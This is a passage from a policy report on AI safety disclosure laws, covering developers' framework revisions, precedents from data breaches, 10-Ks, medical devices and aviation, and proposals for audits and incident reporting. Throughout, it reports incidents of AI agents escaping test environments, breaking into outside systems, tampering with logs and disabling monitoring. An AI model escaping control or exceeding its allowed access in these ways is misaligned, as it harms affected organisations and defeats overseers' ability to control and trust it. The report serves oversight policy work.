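
### Does the risk of penalties make promises vaguer?

If binding frameworks lead companies to promise less, the promises that are hardest to keep should disappear first. A promise to stop training is one of the hardest to keep, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional version less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

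Anthropic explained the change differently. It wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. On this account, a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that carry on, without removing the danger.

The timing of the documents gives that explanation some support. Anthropic published its compliance framework two months before it rewrote the policy. If the compliance framework is what counts under SB 53, Anthropic could have broken the old pause promise without facing the penalty for failing to follow a framework. This protection was incomplete, because a court might decide that the Responsible Scaling Policy counts too, and the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk could apply to either document.

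Anthropic had also loosened the same promise long before any of these laws applied. In October 2024 it stopped committing to pause when its safety measures fell behind, and committed instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That revision weakened, removed or moved 82% of the commitments it materially changed, compared with 93% in the February 2026 revision. Companies do not always publish all their reasons, so Anthropic's lawyers may have influenced both revisions, but the legal explanation isn't necessary for either.

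The other developers' revisions are mixed. Microsoft's shows the clearest link between regulation and a weaker promise. The company had committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog said it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU Code require only one review a year. The change is small, but it is a documented case of a company lowering its standard to the legal minimum.

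Google DeepMind did roughly the opposite. In September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, it removed a number from one of its danger thresholds. The threshold had described AI substantially speeding up AI development, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates", although DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its definitions. In April 2026, after the law took effect, DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven.

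Meta's revision that same month added 57 commitments, the most by any company in a single revision. It also loosened Meta's response to a model that crosses its "high" risk threshold, from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Meta disclosed this change in its changelog.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives companies another reason to be careful about what they promise. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, when its agents had already escaped. If other companies respond by dropping reassurances they cannot support, the public will be better informed. But the Associated Press reported that the state also cited a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise, so companies may also become warier of publishing such findings.

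OpenAI's promises since the Hugging Face attack are hard to test because the company could keep them with a very small improvement. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quoted the company's plans for "more isolated" test environments and for "investing significantly more" in catching misbehaviour.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

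The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The group said the framework required special safeguards to stop any model with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

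OpenAI replied that the group had misread the text. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also conceded that its framework was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's system card.

The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not be sure about its model's autonomy, because a previous, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project also argued that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said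 the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The case depends on how to treat an unclear promise. Stelling and colleagues had already noted in December that the law left it unclear what would count as violating a framework. If a court accepted any reasonable reading, a vague framework would be safer for a company than a precise one, and other developers would learn to write vaguely. If it held companies to an ordinary reader's interpretation, vagueness would also be risky. OpenAI published the disputed wording in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, so the law did not cause the ambiguity, though it did make it valuable.

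A second legal question is whether OpenAI used the system card to change its framework. OpenAI presented the card's explanation as what the framework had always meant, in which case it had made no change to justify. But if the safeguards originally applied to every model rated "high", OpenAI had narrowed the framework through another document. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might then protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it probably would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because it is written for statements.

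No court has ruled on the complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and the state's November lawsuit relies on other laws. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, essentially that a company choose its own plan and be honest about it. The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had published a framework and a system card detailed enough to compare. A vaguer system card would have given the group less evidence.

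Zhu's findings raise a similar question about xAI, although Zhu does not accuse it of breaking the law. In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI materially changed 34 existing commitments and added ten. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes but does not define them. xAI could argue that none of the 44 changes altered the framework as a whole, but that would be hard to defend because 24 of them weakened, removed or moved a commitment. xAI may also have published its reasons somewhere Zhu did not find, or it may fall below the law's revenue threshold.

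### Findings that no law required

Developers have continued to publish unflattering findings that the statutes do not require, including Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins and OpenAI's reports on misaligned agents. Neither fits neatly into a category of information that SB 53 requires companies to publish.

This counts against the prediction that safety publications would shrink to the statutory minimum. It is weaker evidence about system cards and frameworks, because most of these findings appeared in blog posts and separate reports. A company could keep its formal documents bland, which would suit its lawyers, while its researchers published interesting results elsewhere. Anyone who read only the legally required documents would then get a flattering picture of the company.

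### Why the changes may have other causes

Many of the new sections would probably exist without the laws. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed. If so, the law's main effect may be to stop companies from abandoning those practices, which would not appear in any comparison of what they added.

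Shared wording doesn't prove legal pressure either. METR (2025), the nonprofit that later studied OpenAI's agents, published an example framework that any company may copy. It draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on companies' existing policies. Two developers with identical sentences may both have complied with the Code, may both have copied METR, or may have borrowed from each other.

The models also changed. In February 2026 OpenAI had to explain how it handled high cyber risk because it had built a model that reached that level. Anthropic attributed several revisions of its compliance tiers to changes in how it understood the threats. From July onwards, the Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed put every large developer under scrutiny. A system card from August 2026 could be longer than one from August 2025 for any of these reasons.

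1 January 2026 is also a poor dividing line, because companies had known the EU Code since July 2025 and the final text of SB 53 since September. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before SB 53 applied, and xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December. xAI's revision strengthened three commitments, weakened one and added five. Zhu counts it as earlier than the law, though xAI almost certainly wrote it with the law in mind. Counting it as later would hardly change the totals, because the revision was so small.

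The South Korean company Naver has probably not trained a model above California's computing threshold. Yet when it revised its framework in July 2026, it weakened, removed or moved 11 of the 15 existing commitments it materially changed. That is 73%, compared with 72% for all six 2026 revisions together, which suggests that something other than California's law caused these changes. However, fifteen commitments are a small sample, and South Korea's own AI law, which took effect in January 2026, could also have influenced Naver's revision.

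Cohere, G42 and Magic, which are also unlikely to have trained models that large, had published no new numbered version of their frameworks by September 2026, while most of the large American developers had released one that year. The laws may be prompting the large developers to keep their documents current, but smaller developers may also have published less because they have fewer new dangers to write about. Amazon, which has signed the EU Code, had not published a new version since February 2025 either.

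New York may provide a cleaner test when its stricter wording on detail takes effect on 1 January 2027. The companies will be the same and their models will have changed little between December and January, so a sudden gain in detail would be hard to attribute to anything but the new wording. Companies may rewrite their frameworks earlier in anticipation, though.

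## What happened when other industries were made to disclose?

Other industries have seen something close to each of the three effects predicted for the AI laws. Laws that make companies tell people about lost data probably reduced identity theft a little. New disclosure rules made American companies' annual reports longer and more repetitive. A summary scheme for medical-device failures kept millions of reports out of the public database for about two decades. In aviation, by contrast, pilots have sent NASA confidential reports for fifty years, and the public has learned a great deal from them.

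### Data breaches and who finds out first

A data-breach notification law requires a company that loses people's personal information to tell those people. Every US state had one by about 2022. Legislators hoped that people who received a notice would protect themselves, for instance by watching their bank accounts, and that companies would spend more on security to avoid sending one.

States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using identity-theft data from the Federal Trade Commission. They found that adopting a law cut identity theft by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). Corporate breaches caused at most 35% of known identity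 thefts, so if the laws affected only those thefts, they prevented at least 17% of them.

The estimate isn't very stable. An earlier draft of the same study, covering 2002 to 2007, found a fall of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. People who receive a notice may also be more likely to spot a theft and report it, which would hide some of the benefit. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". Kesari objects in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that scholars have treated the laws as if they all did one thing. Some also require notice to regulators, some let private parties sue, and they differ on how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone.

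Nobody will be able to study the AI laws this way. The same few developers fall under California's law wherever their customers are, so there is no comparison group. There is also no agency that collects complaints about AI misbehaviour as the Federal Trade Commission does about identity theft.

A notification law can't make a company report a breach it hasn't noticed, and companies often learn of breaches from somebody else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions the security firm investigated in 2025. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside body told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%, usually to demand money. An AI agent looking for test answers has no such reason to announce itself, so those 14% are less relevant here. Without them, outsiders told the victim about 40% of the time. The figures cover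 only Mandiant's clients, whose cases may have been harder than most.

Breach laws and the AI laws require different parties to report. A company that sends a breach notice was the victim of an intruder, whereas an AI developer owns the model that broke in and holds a record of what it did. The developer should therefore find the evidence more easily, if it looks. Its victims may not be able to find it, because Mandiant warns that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, too short to trace long intrusions. Anthropic told three organisations on 27 July that its models had entered their systems. The earliest entry was in April, so a victim with 90 days of logs would probably have already deleted the relevant ones.

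Breach laws also require notice to people who can act on it, whereas California and New York require AI developers to tell the state but not the organisation whose systems a model has entered. OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia about the Medicare portal, and neither state's AI law would have required that email.

### Annual reports and formulaic text

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing their business, finances and risks. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 of these reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The number of words in sentences repeated verbatim within the same report rose from 800 to nearly 3,300. Stock phrases that appeared in most companies' reports roughly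 tripled, as did phrases carried over from a company's previous report. The text also contained fewer names, dates and figures for its length.

To find out what the extra words were about, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method that groups words into topics according to which ones tend to appear together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth: the fair value of assets, internal financial controls, and risk factors. New rules from the SEC and the accounting standard-setters had required more on each, and the amount of text on each topic jumped in the year its rule took effect. The growth persisted after the researchers controlled for company size, complexity and losses. Lawsuits didn't explain it either, although people often blame cautious lawyers for this kind of writing.

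Companies often wrote especially generic disclosures when a rule was less relevant to them. This was less of a problem with the fair value rules, which seem to have given companies more freedom to write in proportion to the subject's importance to them. SB 53 requires large developers to address all ten matters on its list, but it applies to only a handful of companies, and most of the matters are relevant to them. It should therefore produce less filler than a rule that covers thousands of firms.

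The SEC also told companies in 1998 to write in plain English. Their reports became more readable until 2000, then steadily harder to read. New York's requirement that developers describe their safety practices "in detail" could have a similarly brief effect if nobody enforces it.

Dyer and colleagues claimed only that earlier research associates several of these features with less informative text, not that longer reports are worse. In *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Miller (2017) also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings.

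Investors still learn from the reports. Dyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hope and others, which found that share prices reacted more to specific descriptions of risk, and that these descriptions helped analysts assess risk better. BloombergQuint's *10-K Company Filings Are Actually Worth Reading* describes work by economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago, who found that changes in a company's wording from one year to the next predicted how its shares would perform later. Share prices barely moved when the wording changed, and most investors missed the changes.

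This suggests that repetitive documents can still be useful to someone who compares versions, as Zhu did with the AI safety frameworks. But an investor who spots a change in a 10-K can make money from it, which is a reason to read many dull filings. A researcher who spots a weakened promise in a safety framework can at most publish the finding. With so few people paid to look, a change could go unnoticed for longer in a formulaic safety document than in a formulaic 10-K.

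### Medical devices and the hidden database

Makers of medical devices must generally report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device injures a patient or malfunctions. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors search to judge which devices are safe.

The confidential channel began as a way to cut paperwork. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, thousands of reports arrived each month after scandals over missing reports led to criminal penalties for device companies. About 15 staff reviewed them, and many were nearly identical. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, proposed letting makers of certain devices apply for an exemption from filing each report publicly. They would instead send the agency a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, and reviewers would look for new problems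 or sudden rises.

The FDA's alternative summary reporting scheme started in 2000 with a few devices and a public list of them. It eventually covered about 100 devices, and the FDA stopped publishing the list. Companies submitted 481,000 reports through the scheme in 2017. In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, showed 84 injuries or malfunctions for surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. The hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports for staplers that year, so a doctor who checked MAUDE saw less than 1% of the total.

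After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Reporters at what was then Kaiser Health News searched public records for passing references to the exemptions and questioned the FDA for months before it confirmed that the exemptions existed. Robert Califf, who had run the agency until 2017, told the reporters he had never heard of the scheme.

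Their story appeared in March 2019. The FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, promised to open the data, and in June the agency published 5.7 million reports. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted more than 66,000 stapler incidents since 2001, and 176 deaths, although companies were supposed to report nearly all deaths publicly. Companies appeared to have corrected the reports for only eight of 59 deaths that should never have been in the hidden database. The data firm Pharm3r analysed the release and concluded that the devices in it were much riskier than others the FDA tracked, according to Naked Capitalism's *Opening of Formerly Secret FDA Database Exposes Medical Device Failures, Spurring Lawsuits* (2019), a reprint of a Kaiser Health News article.

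The FDA defended the scheme as a way to handle well-understood problems so that its staff could concentrate on new ones. That was a reasonable aim, and common devices such as blood glucose meters will always produce many reports. But the scheme worked poorly for staplers. The agency received more than 5,100 reports of stapler malfunctions or injuries in the scheme's first 28 months, and one of its officials published an article about them in 2004. Yet it began the review that led to stricter oversight of staplers only after the 2019 story.

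The FDA closed the scheme but still accepts summary reports. Under the replacement scheme, makers of more than 5,600 types of device can file summaries of malfunctions in the public database, where one entry may stand for 156 events. A separate exemption lets companies summarise deaths recorded in medical registries. Jewett (2019), in *Reports Of Patients’ Deaths Linked To Heart Devices Lurk Below Radar*, found that companies were still reporting thousands of deaths to the FDA this way, and that the public could wait up to two years for the details.

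The confidential summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires resemble the hidden spreadsheets, except that the spreadsheets at least covered individual incidents.

In other ways the two cases differ greatly. The FDA received hundreds of thousands of reports a year about familiar faults, while California's law will probably produce very few, each about something unusual. Californians also know that the confidential channel exists, because the law that created it is public. But surgeons saw the staplers fail, so Kwazneski could suspect that reports were missing, whereas no outsider would see an agent tamper with logs inside a developer's own network. A journalist could also request the FDA's records and wait, but California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

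### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

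The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting scheme and asked NASA to run it, because NASA had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in April 1976. Anyone in aviation can send it a report of something that went wrong or nearly did. Unlike the other three precedents, it is voluntary, and it doesn't replace the reports that other rules require.

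Pilots have a strong reason to use it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not fine the pilot or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
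- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it

The phrase "should have known" prevents a pilot from gaining time by not paying attention. California's deadline for AI developers has no such safeguard.

The FAA cannot see the reports or use them to punish anyone, unless they describe crimes or accidents. NASA passes those on with names attached. For all other reports, NASA removes the part of the form that identifies the sender, stamps it with the date and returns it. The pilot then has the only proof that the report was made, and can show it to the FAA if the agency learns of the violation from another source.

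NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days and can phone the sender with questions. If a report reveals a hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts, roughly one alert for every 280 reports. NASA publishes selected reports, with identities removed, in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

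The reports come from all over the industry, and flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent 23% of them in February 2026. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only the staff who work on the most serious risks, which is like accepting reports only from an airline's safety department.

NASA says the reports helped shape the 1981 rule that bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of a flight, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. The system has also had trouble keeping up with reports. According to an older InvestigateWest article, about ten part-time experts read every report but fully processed only 20%.

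NASA can't order anyone to act on what it finds, and a known hazard can persist for years. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (UA.News, 2026) reports that a National Academies review concluded the FAA and the army had not sufficiently identified or addressed recurring collision risks beforehand. The review was not a judgement on NASA's system, but it shows that an industry that is used to reporting near misses can still fail to act on recurring risks.

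AI developers could not copy NASA's aviation reporting system exactly. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but a report about an unreleased model that escaped its test environment must have come from one of perhaps six companies. The system's immunity protects individuals from losing their livelihoods over honest mistakes. It would be harder to justify for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, especially one that had ignored earlier warnings.

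### Design features, checked against the AI laws

These four cases differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of any single rule, but they suggest which features tend to go with useful disclosure. The AI laws have few of those features.

| Feature | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reporting threshold | No: harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | No: same threshold | Partly: one death is enough, but near misses need no separate report |
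| Fixed format | Four items for an incident; free prose for frameworks | Four items; frameworks "in detail" | Detailed incident template, not public |
| Published database of incidents | No; anonymised yearly information from 2027 | No, though the office could require public notices | No |
| Protection for those who report | Some employees; no waiver of penalties for developers | Broader whistleblower law; no waiver | Whistleblower directive; under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
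| Body that analyses reports | Cal OES must review developers' reports | New office, which large developers pay for | AI Office, which can demand further information |

Low reporting thresholds brought in the evidence that made the aviation system useful, but at the FDA they also produced so many reports that they led to the hidden database. If the original 15 reviewers had read the 481,000 summary reports from 2017 individually, each would have had to read about 128 every working day. The threshold should therefore match the staff available. Aviation also keeps urgent, compulsory accident reports separate from voluntary reports of lesser events. The two state AI laws have something like the compulsory reports, but apart from the deception category and the summaries of internal use, they have no equivalent of the voluntary ones.

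Fixed formats help when they require facts, but do harm when they require only a discussion. The required discussions of risk in 10-Ks became generic. But Dyer and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Blankespoor, which found that companies disclosed more figures after the SEC introduced a machine-readable format. The EU's incident template requires facts, including the chain of events and the model involved, but only officials see the completed form. Developers publish their safety frameworks as ordinary prose, which researchers have to compare by hand or with the help of an AI model.

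A published database lets outsiders find patterns the regulator has missed, as the stapler reports showed. It can also mislead people who read it as a measure of safety. After the device maker Medtronic's exemption ended, its public reports about surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, mostly, it seems, because reports that had been kept out of public view were now published. The first year of any public record of AI incidents would probably look alarming for the same reason.

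The evidence on protection differs for people and companies. Pilots reported once the FAA promised not to punish honest mistakes, whereas device makers reported in large numbers after the government threatened them with criminal penalties. SB 53 partly follows this pattern by threatening large developers with fines and protecting some of their staff. But employees who want to tell the state must go to the attorney general, who also enforces the law against their employer. The FAA had NASA handle its reports to avoid that arrangement.

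Analysing incident reports helps only if someone can act on the findings. Bommasani and colleagues expected that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks the reports uncovered, without new powers over AI. That is roughly what happened with staplers, although it took 18 years. The FAA created its system so that airlines would learn of each other's near misses. SB 53 has no such mechanism. If OpenAI had told California in May that its agents were reaching the internet from inside a test system, the state could have issued a general warning, but the law gave it no way to send the report to Anthropic, whose models had been entering other organisations' systems since April.

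## Which proposed changes would alter who reports first?

Most changes that officials and researchers have proposed since July 2026 would let a regulator learn of AI misbehaviour sooner. Only a few would change who tells the public first, by letting outsiders work inside the company and publish their findings or by letting a public authority share what it has learned. The two laws on AI auditors that California passed in September 2026 do neither.

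### A wider duty and a shorter deadline

After the Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53. He wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The current law excludes most of these because it requires harm or a particular kind of deception. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would widen the duty to report and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

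Arnold and Llerena had argued for a lower reporting threshold in July. They would make developers report stolen model weights and loss of control even when nobody has suffered harm. Their test is whether the information would change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Behaviour could meet this test if it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. They would require longer, more burdensome disclosures only for the narrow categories in today's laws.

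The incidents of 2026 show how much each change might matter. The table is based on the assumption that a wider duty covered all five events and that both deadlines started when the developer discovered each one.

| Event | Developer knew | 48-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | First public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a software service inside the company | 5 July | 7 July | 20 July | Developer, August |
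| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July | 22 July | 4 August | Victim, 16 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | 24 July | 26 July | 8 August | Developer, 30 July |
| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki | Probably 21 June | 23 June | 6 July | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | By 12 August | 14 August | 27 August | Government, 24 September |

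For DseWiki and the Medicare portal, most of the earlier notice would come from the wider duty to report. Even with the old 15-day deadline, California would have heard about the wiki 60 days before the public and about the portal 28 days before. A 48-hour deadline would add 13 days to each lead. The shorter deadline matters most in the first row, where it would have brought a warning four days before the agents entered Hugging Face, while a 15-day deadline would have expired a week after that attack ended.

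Neither change would alter the last column, because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Officials might have known about the agents on DseWiki for 73 days while the site's users did not. A wider duty to report in confidence could therefore move reports into private channels, as critics of the laws predict, unless the state or the developer also publishes something.

Newsom's advisers disagree with Arnold and Llerena about how quickly companies should report incidents. The two lawyers think only the most severe incidents need a rapid report, and that a case like Hugging Face could wait while engineers fix the problem. Where a rapid report would interfere with the repair, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. California currently requires only four items in a report, so a company could probably send one within 48 hours without taking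 many people off the repair.

### Models that only the developer uses

Most of the year's known misbehaviour happened in training or testing, before any release. In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 require monitoring of models at those stages, although it had opposed the bill in 2025. The company had just been through the Hugging Face investigation and was already planning to spend more on monitoring, so the requirement might cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not started.

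A monitoring rule would change when the developer finds out about an incident, which can matter more than any reporting deadline. If such a rule had required Anthropic to read its test records within a week, the company could have warned its models' first victim about three months sooner. But the rule would also need a lower reporting threshold, or companies would discover more incidents without having to report most of them.

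Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report regularly on their unreleased models instead of tying disclosure to a release. They cite METR's argument that a regular schedule saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. They want minimum standards for the risk assessments behind SB 53's internal-use summaries. They also object to limits on sharing the results, because the results would be much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

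The recommendations of 18 November go further. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, to standards the state would set. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would not reveal an incident, but officials might learn from it which companies rely most on AI agents for their own research.

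### Auditors whom the company hires

California passed two laws about AI auditors on the same day in September. One of them, SB 813, requires the Government Operations Agency to write rules by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text lets them take payment from the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

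SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation. Each organisation must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but the report need not include anything the organisation found inside a developer. If an organisation discovered that a model had been switching off its monitoring, the law would not require it to tell the state.

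Legislators also removed a reason for developers to hire these auditors voluntarily. An earlier version of the bill would have required courts, in lawsuits over injury or damage, to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle whether the developer took reasonable care.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of an AI company's compliance with state law. Auditors must stay independent of the companies they examine, and may not assign staff to audit work that those staff were materially responsible for as employees of the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must describe each deficiency they find and any gaps in their access.

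All of this goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to send its report to the state or the public. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a whistleblower clause that protects an auditor's employees when they report that the auditor is breaking the rules, but not when they tell the attorney general that the audited company's model has been breaking into other people's computers. The registry could make audits more trustworthy, but under these terms the developer would still decide whether anyone else learned the result.

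Illinois made audits compulsory for large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), most of the act applies from 1 January 2027 and the yearly audits from 1 January 2028. An independent auditor must check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and how the results are published, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Carahsoft, a technology reseller that summarises the law for customers, says that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and also go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

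New York nearly adopted such a rule first. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, required a yearly outside audit with a published summary, but the final law dropped the requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois's 2028 start date gives auditors about a year and a half to build the expertise they need.

An Illinois auditor could be the first to report publicly that a developer had broken its framework, though probably not quickly. If an agent disabled its monitoring in February 2028 and an auditor found the record in December, the public might read about it in January 2029, eleven months after the event. The auditor checks compliance, so the agent's behaviour might not appear in the report if the company had followed its framework in responding. Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours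 to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). But the state uses the same narrow definition of an incident as California.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a developer all year could learn of misbehaviour almost as soon as the company's own staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. How far these promises change who reports first will depend on whether the evaluators can read training logs and whether their contracts let them publish.

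Anthropic had already suggested terms for a compulsory version in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill for a July hearing, quotes them at length. Evaluators would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and could question its staff. They would then publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the company's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would have to protect secrets such as a model's architecture, but could otherwise publish concerns about the report and the company's conduct during the review.

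This freedom to publish would do more than any other proposal to make outsiders the first to report publicly. METR and Redwood Research had much less freedom to publish when they studied the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's terms still have a gap because they give evaluators access to models and reports but do not clearly mention raw logs. An evaluator who relied on the company's risk report in June 2026 would have missed the break-ins, which Anthropic had not yet noticed.

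The other weakness is that companies pay their own evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. An evaluator who embarrasses one client could lose the next. Newsom's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. They also suggest that it license evaluators and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence.

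The same recommendations would require evaluators to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on the Turkish news agency Anadolu. This would close the largest gap in SB 813 by making an outside party a regular source of first notices to the state, though it would not by itself inform the public.

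| Outside party | Starts | Must the developer accept it? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification organisations, SB 813 | Rules by 1 January 2028 | No | The developer; the state gets a report on methods |
| Registered auditors, AB 1405 | 1 January 2029 | No | The developer |
| Illinois auditors, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer and the state; the public in redacted form |
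| Embedded evaluators | Pledged in September 2026 | Voluntary | Depends on the contract |
| Licensed verifiers, as Newsom's advisers propose | Needs a new law | Yes | State regulators, unredacted |

### Insiders, investigators and shutdown orders

Extending whistleblower protection may be the easiest way to get earlier reports. Newsom's advisers would add contractors and former employees to the people SB 53 protects. The contractors could include staff at testing companies such as Irregular, and the former employees could include engineers who left a laboratory because of what they saw. Their reports would still be confidential, so the public would learn nothing from them directly.

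Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have investigative powers, because officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event. An investigator can obtain information a company has not volunteered, as California's attorney general did when he obtained OpenAI's total of more than 80 losses of control. Cal OES has no similar power under SB 53. The two lawyers also want regulators to be able to make rules, as New York's office will, so that they could add a new type of incident to the list without waiting for legislators.

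The proposed changes would also let governments share reports more widely, including with the public, companies that might have the same weakness, and allied countries. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under an agreement. If California could have done the same, a 14 August notice about the Medicare portal might have reached Australia 27 days before OpenAI's email. Of these proposals, passing warnings to companies is the closest to NASA's aviation alerts and would most often make the state the first to tell the public.

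The recommendation that drew most attention would let state officials halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would stand while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

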